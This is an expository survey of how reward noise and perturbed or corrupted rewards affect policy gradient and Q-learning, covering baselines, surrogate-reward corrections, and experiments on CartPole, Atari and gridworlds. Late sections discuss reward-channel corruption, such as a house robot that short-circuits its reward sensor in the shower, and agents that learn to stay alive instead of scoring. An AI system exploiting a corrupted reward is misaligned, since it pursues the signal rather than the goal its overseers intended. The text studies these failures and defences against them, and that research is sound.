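*Small steps no more* leaves open why high learning rates cause longer delays, but the first few updates explain much of it. All four parameters start equal, so after the first reward $R$, the chosen action's parameter exceeds the others by $\eta R$. If the learner draws the second-best action and receives its mean reward of 0.05, this gap is 0.5 for $\eta = 10$ and 50 for $\eta = 1000$. With a gap of 50, each other action has a probability of about $2\times10^{-22}$, so the learner will not try any of them in a practical run.

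If we treat a lead of more than 15 as permanent over a million steps, these first moves imply that about 37% of runs with $\eta = 1000$ should get stuck on a wrong action, which fits the three in ten observed. Without reward noise, the figure would be 50%, because the top two actions would always give a positive reward and the learner would stick with whichever it drew first. With noise, the second-best action sometimes gives a negative reward, and the learner then drops it. So the large learning rate causes the sticking here, and the reward noise makes it slightly less common.

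### Gaussian noise and the cost of a high learning rate

The simulation used Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover it. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) partly covers this case. It studies a continuous-time version of the algorithm in which each action's reward has its own level of Gaussian noise, and proves convergence to the best action at any constant learning rate. It also assumes that no two actions have the same mean reward.

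For the ordinary step-by-step algorithm with Gaussian rewards, their proof requires a small learning rate, and the limit falls steeply as the noise grows. For two actions with mean rewards of 0.1 and 0 and no baseline, their condition allows a rate of about 0.006 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but only about 0.00015 if it is 2. Higher rates may still work, since the condition is only sufficient.

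Convergence in the limit also doesn't determine how much reward the learner loses on the way. The standard measure is regret, the total expected reward lost compared with always taking the best action. A good bandit algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. In continuous time, Jia and Ouyang prove logarithmic regret for two actions if $\eta < \Delta/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the larger of the two variances. The rough calculation above gives the same limit on $\eta$.

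In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found a sharp learning-rate threshold for two actions, proportional to the gap between their mean rewards. Regret is logarithmic on every problem below the threshold, but above it, regret grows like a power of the number of steps on some problems. The probability of being stuck on the worse action still goes to zero, but so slowly that the rare stuck runs dominate the average regret.

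### An early lead can reinforce itself

With more than two actions, even the exact gradient can temporarily favour the second-best one. The expected change in an action's parameter is

$$\eta\,\pi(a)\,(\mu_a - \bar\mu),$$

where $\mu_a$ is the action's mean reward and $\bar\mu$ is the policy's current average. Suppose the best action pays 1 on average, the second-best pays 0.9, and many others pay 0, so that $\bar\mu$ is close to 0 at first. If the second-best action is 12% more likely than the best one, its parameter grows faster, because $1.12 \times 0.9$ is slightly more than 1. Its lead then widens until the policy has mostly abandoned the actions that pay 0. A few lucky rewards or draws early in training can create such a lead.

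In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) constructed a problem of this kind with Gaussian noise, in which the second-best action has a mean reward slightly below that of the best action, by a gap $\Delta$. If the learning rate is larger than a certain multiple of $\Delta^2$, regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. Several actions are tied at 0, so the convergence theorems that exclude ties don't apply. But separating the tied means by a tiny amount would make the continuous-time theorem apply and would hardly change the loss over any fixed number of steps.

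A sufficiently low learning rate prevents the early lead. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proved logarithmic growth of regret for a given learning rate if

$$\eta \le \frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(nk)},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $k$ is the number of actions, and $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest gaps between the best action and a worse one. For ten actions, a million steps and gaps of 0.1 and 1, the limit is about 0.000005. The regret bound is proportional to $1/\eta$, so such a low rate gives only a weak guarantee in practice.

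All these results concern bandits. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends convergence at any constant learning rate to bandit policies whose actions share parameters through features. Mei, Dai and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't immediately carry over to tasks with several states.

### Natural policy gradient can lock in a choice

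Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient to take account of how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. With exact gradients it converges much faster than the plain method. With sampled actions and a softmax policy, it changes only the parameter of the action taken:

$$\theta(a_t) \leftarrow \theta(a_t) + \alpha\,\frac{r_t - b}{\pi(a_t)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $b$ the baseline. The plain update multiplies by $1-\pi(a_t)$, which goes to 0 as the policy becomes certain, whereas here the factor $1/\pi(a_t)$ goes to 1. If the reward stays above the baseline, each repetition of an action therefore raises its parameter by at least a fixed amount. The probabilities of the other actions shrink exponentially and have a finite sum, so the learner may never try them again.

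Chung and colleagues showed that a policy gradient can converge to the worse action in a two-action bandit where the better action always gives a reward of 1 and the worse action always gives 0. With a baseline of −1, both rewards are above the baseline, so taking either action makes it more likely to be chosen again. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs converged to the worse action.

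They also proved that for any negative baseline and any constant step size, the learner has a positive probability of taking the worse action forever. With a step size of 1, a baseline of −1 and even odds at the start, this probability is about 41%. The first draw of the worse action reduces the better one's probability from 50% to 12%, the second to 4%, and the third to 1.5%.

Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem in this bandit. The better action's reward is then above the baseline and the worse action's is below it, so an update after either action makes the better action more likely.

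### Equal variance, different outcomes

Variance doesn't determine whether natural policy gradient gets stuck, even though reducing it is the usual reason for using a baseline. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines at equal distances above and below the minimum-variance one give the same variance. Chung and colleagues compared such a pair on a three-action bandit with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The initial policy took the worst action about 88% of the time and the best one less than 1%.

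Chung and colleagues made 15 runs for each baseline. With the baseline half a point below the minimum-variance one, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the action with a reward of 0.7. With the baseline half a point above it, every run reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly. They call the behaviour with a low baseline committal, because the learner tends to repeat its recent actions, and the behaviour with a high baseline non-committal, because the learner tends to move away from them.

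Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended on a suboptimal policy. This baseline gives most weight to rewards from rare actions. If the policy takes the three actions with probabilities of 10%, 89% and 1%, weighting each reward by the inverse of its probability gives a baseline of about 0.10. The second-best action's reward of 0.7 is above this baseline, so its probability rises further each time the learner takes it.

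Chung and colleagues proved that in this bandit the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy with positive probability, while another baseline that gives higher-variance gradient estimates leads to the best policy with probability 1. A constant baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best policy because only the best action's reward lies above it. Choosing such a baseline requires some advance knowledge of the rewards.

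For the two-action bandit, the paper analyzes a baseline that differs from the minimum-variance one by a constant $\epsilon$. The learner can converge to the worse action if $\epsilon$ is below −1, and it converges to the better one if $\epsilon$ is between −1 and 1. If $\epsilon$ is 1 or more, the paper proves only that the better action's parameter will exceed any given level at some point.

They think the underlying problem is that the policy chooses its own training data, so a bad update leads to worse data and then more bad updates. They proved that the learner converges to the best policy if a separate sampling rule keeps the probability of trying each action high enough. They also found committal and non-committal behaviour with the plain gradient and in tasks with several states.

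### A reward error acts like a shift in the baseline

Rewards in these bandits are deterministic, so the randomness comes entirely from the choice of actions. Their relevance to reward noise is an inference, though a simple one. The update depends on the observed reward minus the baseline, and

$$(r + \varepsilon) - b = r - (b - \varepsilon).$$

A positive reward error has the same effect on a policy gradient update as a lower baseline, and a negative error the same effect as a higher one. A positive error makes the learner more likely to repeat the action it just took, whether or not the action is good. If the errors vary widely enough, no baseline can ensure that every update goes in the right direction.

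The damage is limited because the errors still average to zero. In the two-action bandit with a baseline of 0.5, a reward raised by noise can make the worse action more likely for a while. But that action's average reward of 0 is below the baseline, so its parameter tends to fall again as the learner keeps taking it. With a baseline of −1, the average update reinforces the worse action even without noise, and reward noise only makes learning more erratic.

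Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, compared natural policy gradient with and without reward noise, using the policy's expected reward as the baseline. They prove that if the learner observes the exact mean reward of each action it takes, no update makes the policy worse, whatever the constant learning rate. When the observed rewards are noisy, a good action can give a reward below the baseline, and the update then makes the policy worse.

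Dividing by $\pi(a_t)$ makes such mistakes large. Suppose the better action gives an average reward of 1 with noise of plus or minus 2, the worse one gives 0, and the policy takes the better one 1% of the time. With a step size of 0.1, a single reward of −1 lowers the better action's parameter by about 10, which reduces that action's probability from 1% to about 0.00004%. The plain gradient would lower the same parameter by about 0.1.

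To ensure progress on average despite the noise, Mei, Chung and colleagues use a learning rate proportional to $\pi(a_t)$ and to the difference between the action's true mean and the baseline. The factor $\pi(a_t)$ cancels the division by the same probability, so updates for rare actions are no longer especially large. They prove that, with this learning rate, the policy converges to the best one and its expected shortfall declines like $1/t$. But the learner doesn't know the true means, and Mei and colleagues describe the baseline in this result as unrealistic.

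They also show that the variance of the natural gradient estimate is unbounded with or without the baseline, so they argue that the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. When the policy takes one action almost all the time, the baseline, which is the policy's expected reward, is close to that action's mean reward. The reward minus the baseline is then close to zero on average, so sampling the action no longer keeps raising its probability.

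### Using reward noise to escape

A softmax policy that already favours a bad action is called saturated, and the plain gradient is slow to leave it because the factor $1-\pi(a_t)$ multiplies rewards by almost zero. *Analysis of an Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, 2021) proposes an estimator that uses reward noise to escape. The estimator also uses errors in the baseline, which bias the estimate.

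One way to get both effects is to change only the chosen action's parameter, by $\eta(R_t-b)$. If $b$ is the policy's expected reward, this has the same average as the plain gradient, because

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta(a)}\sum_c \pi(c)\mu_c = \pi(a)\Big(\mu_a - \sum_c\pi(c)\mu_c\Big).$$

But the update no longer contains the factor $1-\pi(a_t)$. When the policy is saturated, the difference $R_t-b$ is almost entirely reward error, so the favoured action's parameter follows a random walk that eventually leads out of the saturated region. A baseline that is too high makes the difference negative on average, so the policy leaves the region sooner, while one that is too low further strengthens the policy's preference for the bad action.

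The gain grows quickly as the policy becomes more saturated. Take two actions whose means differ by 1, with a noise standard deviation of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. If the bad action's parameter is 10 above the good one's, the plain gradient takes about 110,000 steps to make the actions equally likely, while the random walk typically takes about 22,000. If the gap is 20, the plain gradient takes about 2.4 billion steps and the random walk about 88,000. The random walk can also widen the gap before closing it, so some runs take much longer.

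In experiments on bandits and several multi-step tasks, Garg found the new estimator more robust to saturation than the regular one. One task was a chain of five states where every reward had normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. When Garg removed the noise, the new estimator did worse from saturated starting policies, which supports the explanation. In a harder chain with a uniform starting policy, it did much worse than the regular estimator, even with an optimistic baseline.

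### Two actions with the same mean

Value learners avoided the noisy action even when it was as good as the safe one. The convergence theorems that hold at any constant learning rate exclude equally good actions, so they don't establish whether policy gradients do the same. Lattimore's regret bound allows ties for the best action, but regret is the same whichever tied action the learner chooses, so the bound can't be used to settle the question either.

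A rough calculation suggests that the plain gradient leans the other way, towards the noisy action. Suppose both actions have a mean reward of 0, only one of them is noisy, and the baseline is 0. The safe action's reward then never changes the policy. Let $q$ be the probability of the noisy action and $z = \theta(\text{noisy}) - \theta(\text{safe})$ the difference between the parameters. With probability $q$ the learner takes the noisy action and $z$ changes by $2\eta(1-q)\varepsilon$, so $z$ has no drift and its variance per step is

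$$4\eta^2\sigma^2\,q(1-q)^2.$$

This variance is about 100 times smaller when the policy takes the noisy action 99% of the time than when it takes the safe action 99% of the time. The policy therefore changes much more slowly once it favours the noisy action. By contrast, the $\varepsilon$-greedy learner's estimate changed quickly while the noisy action looked good.

For small learning rates, the time needed to move $z$ a distance $L$ grows like $e^{L}$ towards the safe action and like $e^{2L}$ towards the noisy one. After a long time $t$, the policy will therefore be stuck either about $\log t$ away on the safe side or about half as far away on the noisy side. A random walk without drift reaches the nearer point first with probability 2/3, so the learner should favour the noisy action in about two thirds of long runs.

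This preference requires the baseline to equal the common mean and the other action's reward to be constant. Otherwise, rewards from either action change the policy. By the same calculation, the policy then eventually settles on each action in about half of the runs, although the noisier action keeps a small advantage for a while.

Natural policy gradient instead favours the safe action in this bandit. Suppose the step size is 0.1, the errors are plus or minus 1, and the policy takes the noisy action 1% of the time. The next noisy reward moves $z$ by 10 in either direction. If $z$ moves towards the noisy action, later rewards change it by about 0.1 each, and the policy typically returns to even odds within several thousand steps. If $z$ moves towards the safe action, the learner will not try the noisy action again for about two million steps on average.

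## Correcting perturbed rewards with surrogate rewards

So far we have assumed that reward errors average to zero, but many real errors don't. For example, a sensor that sometimes misses a success but never reports a false one makes every successful action look worse than it is, and averaging more readings doesn't correct this bias.

Wang and colleagues study perturbed rewards, where the learner observes a random reward whose distribution depends on the true one. They replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward, a corrected number whose average equals the true reward. A single surrogate reward can still be far from the true reward, but the correction turns the biased error into zero-mean noise, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

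### When flipped rewards are harmless

Suppose the true reward $r$ is 0 or 1. The sensor reads a true 1 as 0 with probability $e_+$ and a true 0 as 1 with probability $e_-$. The average observed reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = e_- + (1 - e_+ - e_-)\,r.$$

With $e_+ = 0.2$ and $e_- = 0.1$, a true reward of 1 is observed as 0.8 on average, and a true reward of 0 as 0.1. The average error is therefore −0.2 when the true reward is 1 and +0.1 when it is 0. Flips make a nonzero average error unavoidable, because misreading a 1 always lowers the reward and misreading a 0 always raises it.

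The bias does not change which arm of a bandit looks best if each flip rate is the same everywhere and the two rates add up to less than 1. The observed average then rises linearly with the true reward, so the flips only shrink the gap between arms, here to 0.7 of its true size. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses the same linear relation for programs that mark a language model's answers. If the rates add up to 1, the observed reward contains no information about the true one. If they add up to more than 1, the observed average falls as the true reward rises, and the worst arm looks best.

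### When flips change the best policy

The constant $e_-$ in the formula is a small bonus that the learner collects on average at every step, whatever it does. In a task that never ends, every policy collects the same bonus, so it can be ignored, but it matters when the length of the task depends on the policy. Suppose a robot can finish a job in one step for a reward of 1, or wander for ten steps and end with nothing. Without discounting, the observed total averages 0.8 for finishing the job and 1 (ten times 0.1) for wandering, so the learner will prefer to wander.

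Flip rates that differ between states or actions can also reverse the ranking of actions. If arm A gives a reward of 1 in 80% of pulls but its sensor misses 40% of those rewards, its observed average is 0.48. Arm B gives a reward of 1 in 60% of pulls and has a perfect sensor, so its observed average is 0.6 and it looks better than A.

With more than two reward levels, even constant error rates can be harmful. The error rates now form a reward confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $c_{jk}$ is the probability that the learner observes level $k$ when the true reward is level $j$. Take the levels −1, 0 and 1 and the matrix

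$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first row, for example, a true reward of −1 is observed as −1 in 80% of cases and as 0 in 20%. The observed averages for true rewards of −1, 0 and 1 are −0.8, 0 and 0.6. These are in the right order but are no longer a linear function of the true rewards. An action that gives 1 in 55% of cases and −1 otherwise has a true average of 0.1, but its observed average is −0.03, so it looks worse than an action that always gives 0.

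### The surrogate reward

The correction follows from two equations. Let $x_1$ be the number the learner uses when it observes 1, and $x_0$ the number it uses when it observes 0. The averages should be right for both true rewards:

$$(1-e_+)\,x_1 + e_+\,x_0 = 1, \qquad e_-\,x_1 + (1-e_-)\,x_0 = 0.$$

The solution is

$$x_1 = \frac{1-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}, \qquad x_0 = \frac{-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}.$$

With flip rates of 20% for a true 1 and 10% for a true 0, an observed 1 becomes $0.9/0.7 = 1.286$ and an observed 0 becomes $-0.1/0.7 = -0.143$. A true 1 then gives $0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1$ on average, and a true 0 gives $0.1 \times 1.286 - 0.9 \times 0.143 = 0$. On average, the wandering robot now gets a total of 0 for ten steps without reward and 1 for finishing the job.

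For any two reward levels $r_+$ and $r_-$, the same steps give

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-} & \text{if the learner observes } r_+, \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-e_+)\,r_- - e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-} & \text{if it observes } r_-. \end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues took the idea from work by Natarajan and colleagues on training classifiers with mislabelled data, where the correction applies to the loss. They extended it to any number of reward levels. If $R$ is the list of true levels and $\hat R$ the list of surrogate rewards, the averages are right when $C\hat R = R$, so

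$$\hat R = C^{-1}R,$$

provided $C$ has an inverse. For the three-level matrix above, an observed −1 becomes −1.24, an observed 0 becomes −0.06 and an observed 1 becomes 1.71. The action worth 0.1 then has an average surrogate reward of 0.1. For continuous rewards, they divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as a level. More intervals describe the reward more precisely but leave more error rates to estimate.

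The surrogate reward is noisier than the observed one. In the two-level example, its two possible values are 1.429 apart, so its variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 1.429^2 = 0.327$ when the true reward is 1 and $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 1.429^2 = 0.184$ when it is 0, compared with 0.16 and 0.09 for the observed reward. This extra noise is bounded, so tabular Q-learning still converges to the optimal Q-values, as Wang and colleagues prove.

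The correction makes the error zero-mean only if the sensor errs randomly and independently at each reading. If a camera instead always misreads the same 10% of the worthless states as successes, the matrix is the same, but each of those states has a surrogate reward of 1.286 at every visit, and the learner will seek them out. No formula based on average error rates can remove this fixed noise.

### What the flips cost in samples

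Wang and colleagues also bound the number of samples that a version of Q-learning needs. Compared with learning from true rewards, the bound grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\det(C)^2},$$

where $\det(C)$ is the determinant of the confusion matrix. For two levels, the determinant is $1-e_+-e_-$, so the factor is $1/0.7^2 \approx 2.04$ in the example. If the rates added up to 0.9, it would be 100.

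Suppose two bandit arms give a reward of 1 in 60% and 50% of pulls. With true rewards, it takes 196 pulls of each arm for the gap between their average rewards to equal two standard errors. With the flips, it takes 406, whether the learner uses observed or surrogate rewards, because the correction multiplies the gap and the standard error by the same factor. The flips therefore cause all of the extra sampling. A bandit learner that only compares average binary rewards gains nothing from surrogate rewards if the flip rates are the same for every arm.

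The factor can greatly overstate the effect of the noise in other settings. In the proof, the number of samples depends on the larger of two quantities, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ for the random transitions and $M^2/\det(C)^2$ for the rewards, where $M$ is the number of reward levels. With a discount of 0.99 and the rates above, these are 10,000 and about 8, so the flips wouldn't raise this bound. (The theorem as printed keeps only the determinant.) With many levels, the determinant itself becomes misleading. If there are ten evenly spaced levels and half of the readings are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine levels, the factor is about 2.2 million, although the correction multiplies the variance of the observed reward by only about 5.

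### Estimating the confusion matrix

In practice nobody hands the learner the error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them during training by a majority vote:

1. For each state and action, the program stores the rewards observed there.
2. It takes the most frequent one as the true reward.
3. It pools all the states and actions with the same presumed true reward and counts how often each level appeared there. These frequencies form one row of the estimated matrix.
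4. It computes surrogate rewards from the estimated matrix and updates the estimate as more rewards arrive.

The majority vote quickly becomes reliable if errors are infrequent. With a flip rate of 20%, a majority of 11 readings is wrong about 1.2% of the time. The learner can also discard old readings, and in a small test problem, its estimates then followed error rates that changed during training. If the rates differ by state, the learner can keep a separate matrix for each state, though it then has less data for each.

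The method requires each state-action pair to always give the same true reward. Suppose the observed rewards for an action are 80% ones and 20% zeros. The true reward may always be 1, with a sensor that reads 0 a fifth of the time, or it may be 1 only 80% of the time, with a perfect sensor. Both cases produce the same readings, so no counting rule can distinguish them.

Even when rewards are deterministic, readings that are 80% ones could come from an action that always gives a reward of 1, with a sensor that misreads 20% of ones, or from an action that always gives a reward of 0, with a sensor that misreads 80% of zeros. Majority voting rules out the second explanation by assuming that the most common reading is the true reward. With two reward levels, this assumption requires flip rates below one half.

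Not every mistake in the estimates is serious. If the program uses $\hat e_+$ and $\hat e_-$ instead of the true rates, the average surrogate reward for levels 0 and 1 is

$$\frac{(e_- - \hat e_-) + (1-e_+-e_-)\,r}{1-\hat e_+-\hat e_-}.$$

A mistake in $\hat e_+$ only rescales the rewards as long as the denominator stays positive, but a mistake in $\hat e_-$ adds a small bonus or penalty at every step, which matters if episodes vary in length.

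Flip rates can be estimated from a few cases whose true rewards are known. *CleanRM* (2026) does this for models that learn rewards from human feedback, combining a lot of noisy feedback with a little clean feedback. It estimates flip rates that vary from sample to sample and corrects the training loss with weights of the same form as the surrogate reward. The corrected loss is unbiased only if the estimated rates are right. For language models, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the rates on held-out examples. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses PPO to train agents that operate a computer. It applies the reward correction to rewards from a vision model that judges whether the agent has completed its task.

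### CartPole

Wang and colleagues first tested their method on CartPole, where the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The true reward is 1 for every step, up to 200 steps, and the noise turns some of them into −1. The table shows the average score over the last 30 episodes for five algorithms, with the observed rewards and with surrogate rewards based on estimated noise rates. CEM, the cross-entropy method, samples many policies and keeps the best. SARSA is an on-policy algorithm similar to Q-learning, and the last two columns are versions of the deep Q-network.

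| Noise rate | Reward | Q-learning | CEM | SARSA | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | observed | 170.0 | 98.1 | 165.2 | 187.2 | 187.8 |
| 0.1 | surrogate | 181.9 | 99.3 | 171.5 | 200.0 | 185.6 |
| 0.3 | observed | 134.9 | 28.8 | 144.4 | 173.4 | 168.6 |
| 0.3 | surrogate | 161.1 | 82.2 | 159.6 | 186.7 | 200.0 |
| 0.7 | observed | 56.6 | 19.2 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.7 | surrogate | 172.1 | 83.0 | 174.4 | 189.3 | 191.3 |

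The average observed reward explains this pattern well. At noise rate $\omega$, the average is $1-2\omega$ per step, or 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4 at the three noise rates. At 0.7, each extra step lowers the learner's total observed reward by 0.4 on average, so the learner maximizes that total by dropping the pole as soon as it can. The scores of 12 to 19 for four of the algorithms suggest that they learned to do that.

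At a noise rate of 0.3, balancing the pole is still the best policy under the noisy rewards, but the correction makes it easier to learn. An observed 1 becomes 1.86 and an observed −1 stays at −1. This raises the average reward per step from 0.4 to 1, while the standard deviation rises only from 0.92 to 1.31. At a noise rate of 0.1, the noisy and corrected rewards are similar, and so are the scores.

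The good scores that Wang and colleagues report at a noise rate of 0.7 are puzzling, because a majority vote should fail there. Most readings are −1, so the vote would take −1 as the true reward in nearly every state. The surrogate rewards would then average about −1 instead of 1, and the learner would drop the pole. Yet in their plots the estimated rates approach the true ones even at 0.9. Wang and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the program used the fact that CartPole's true reward is always 1. The scores with known rates, which don't depend on the vote, are about as good at 0.7, with 177.6 for Q-learning and 195.2 for the dueling network.

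Wang and colleagues also tried a running average of the observed rewards, a simple version of Romoff and colleagues' reward estimator. With this average, SARSA and both deep networks scored between 13 and 16 at a noise rate of 0.7, because the average converges to −0.4. When they averaged the surrogate rewards instead, four of the five algorithms did slightly better than with the correction alone.

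### Pendulum and Atari

In Pendulum, the learner swings up a pendulum and keeps it upright, and the reward is a continuous number between about −16 and 0. Wang and colleagues divided this range into 17 levels and tested two algorithms. NAF, a Q-learning method for continuous actions, scored −4.48, −4.52 and −7.35 at noise rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 when trained on the observed rewards. With surrogate rewards based on the known matrix, it scored −0.89, −1.15 and −2.26, where 0 would be perfect. The correction helped the other algorithm, DDPG, less at the two lower noise rates, where its score rose from −1.03 to −0.87 and from −1.23 to −1.03.

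The Atari experiments trained PPO for 50 million steps on most games. A screen image almost never recurs exactly, so the program treated each batch of 32 adjacent images as one state when estimating the matrix. The table gives the average scores on five games.

| Noise rate | Reward | Alien | Carnival | Phoenix | MsPacman | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | observed | 1835 | 1239 | 4609 | 1709 | 849 |
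| 0.1 | surrogate, known rates | 1737 | 3967 | 7586 | 2547 | 1611 |
| 0.1 | surrogate, estimated rates | 2844 | 5515 | 5669 | 2295 | 2334 |
| 0.3 | observed | 538 | 920 | 2600 | 1110 | 409 |
| 0.3 | surrogate, known rates | 1669 | 4220 | 4172 | 1470 | 728 |
| 0.3 | surrogate, estimated rates | 1543 | 4094 | 2589 | 1591 | 262 |

In their published abstract, Wang and colleagues report average gains with estimated noise rates of 84.6% when the true rate is 0.1 and 80.8% when it is 0.3. These figures compare total scores over the five games, so games with large scores count for more. The scores in the preprint's table give the same gain at 0.3, but 82.2% at 0.1. Carnival accounts for about half of the total gain at 0.1 and 70% at 0.3.

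The correction didn't help in every game. At a noise rate of 0.1, the score on Alien was slightly lower with the known rates than with no correction. At 0.3, using estimated rates lowered the score on Seaquest by about a third and left the score on Phoenix almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues trained three policies per game unless they state otherwise, and the table doesn't show how much their scores varied. The small differences on Alien and Phoenix could easily be due to chance, and perhaps the one on Seaquest could be too. Chance may also explain the surprising result that estimated rates did better than known rates at 0.1.

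The large gains are harder to attribute to chance, and the per-step bonus could plausibly explain them. In these games most steps give a true reward of 0. If noise turns 10% of the zeros into ones, and the agent scores a true point once every 50 steps, false points outnumber real ones by about five to one. The agent then learns mainly to stay alive. At a noise rate of 0.7 with symmetric flips, scoring a point would even lower the average observed reward for that step from 0.7 to 0.3. PPO with observed rewards scored exactly 0 on Seaquest at that rate, which fits an agent that survives and avoids scoring.

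The correction can get easier as the noise rate rises. In Pong the true rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and symmetric noise swaps the two outer levels with probability $\omega$. The determinant is $1-2\omega$, so the sample factor is 25 at a noise rate of 0.6 but about 1.6 at 0.9. If the learner knows the rate, a sensor with a noise rate of 0.9 is almost as useful as one with a rate of 0.1.

### When the error depends on the state

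Wang and colleagues assume that each error is drawn independently, with probabilities given by a fixed matrix. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had studied a model without these assumptions, in which the corruption is a fixed function of the state. Their example is a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and observes the maximum reward there every time.

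They proved that if any corruption is possible, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. For every world with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world in which each state's true reward is $1-r$ instead of $r$, but corruption makes the observed rewards identical. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its total true rewards in the two add up to the number of steps. An agent that earns 90% of the possible reward in one world earns 10% in the other. So any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

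The ambiguity in estimating flip rates is a small case of the same problem. An action whose true reward is always 1, with a 20% flip rate, produces the same distribution of observed rewards as one whose true reward is always 0, with an 80% flip rate. The theorem doesn't apply to Wang and colleagues' method because they assume that errors are random and, when they estimate the rates, that the majority of observed rewards is correct. Everitt and colleagues note that their results don't cover cases where the exact relation between observed and true rewards is known.

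Everitt and colleagues next showed that milder assumptions are not enough. They supposed that only a few states are corrupt, that many states have high rewards, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They compared an agent that maximises observed reward with a Bayesian one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. In some problems of this kind, both lose $1 - 1/n$ per step compared with the best policy, where $n$ is the number of states that may be corrupt. With 25 such states, the loss is 0.96 out of a possible 1. The Bayesian agent fails because, after visiting every state, it settles on the one that seems best given the evidence, but the same observations could come from a world where that state is nearly worthless, and the agent cannot distinguish the two.

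### Checking a state from elsewhere

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, is to give the agent information about a state while it is in a different one. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can learn all the true rewards in finite time, on average, if it can observe each state's reward from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states, where at most $q$ states are corrupt. In the second case the agent takes a majority vote, so three observing states are enough if at most one state is corrupt.

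Both papers therefore rely on majority votes, but Wang and colleagues count repeated readings of a state's reward from that same state, while Everitt and colleagues count readings of it from different states. Repeated readings work for Wang and colleagues because each has a fresh error. If the error belongs to the state the agent is in, all the readings from that state are wrong in the same way, and only readings from other states can correct them. Everitt and colleagues judge that careful human evaluations given in a safe setting could meet their condition, as could stories that describe many situations. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't, because the agent observes a state's reward only in that state.

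If no such feedback is available, the agent can avoid pursuing the highest observed reward. A quantilising agent, an idea from Jessica Taylor, visits all the states, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least $\delta$, and stays there. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it probably picks a good one. Under the assumptions above, and with the best choice of $\delta$, its average loss per step is at most

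$$1 - \Big(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\Big)^2,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this is about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also has one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Softmax Q-learning chooses actions using a softmax over its estimated Q-values.

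| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, where it observed a reward of about 0.92 per step. The quantiliser did much better on average, but its results varied widely because in each run it stayed on either a good tile or the corrupt one.

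The results with one goal tile don't fit the definition of the quantiliser. The same tiles, the goals and the corrupt tile, qualify at all three values of $\delta$, so with one goal the agent should choose it half the time and average about 0.45 for every $\delta$. The reported averages instead fall from 0.378 to 0.049 as $\delta$ rises, far more than chance would produce in 100 runs. With two and four goals, the averages should be about 0.60 and 0.72, and the reported ones are reasonably close. The implementation may differ from the definition in a way that matters only when goal tiles are rare.

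### The distributional reward critic

The methods of Everitt and colleagues require extra feedback or many good states. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) stays closer to the random errors of Wang and colleagues but drops some of their assumptions. Rewards can be continuous, the learner doesn't need repeated readings of the same state, and the errors may change which policy is best. A neural network called the reward critic replaces the majority vote. It generalises between similar situations, so it can use readings from many states at once.

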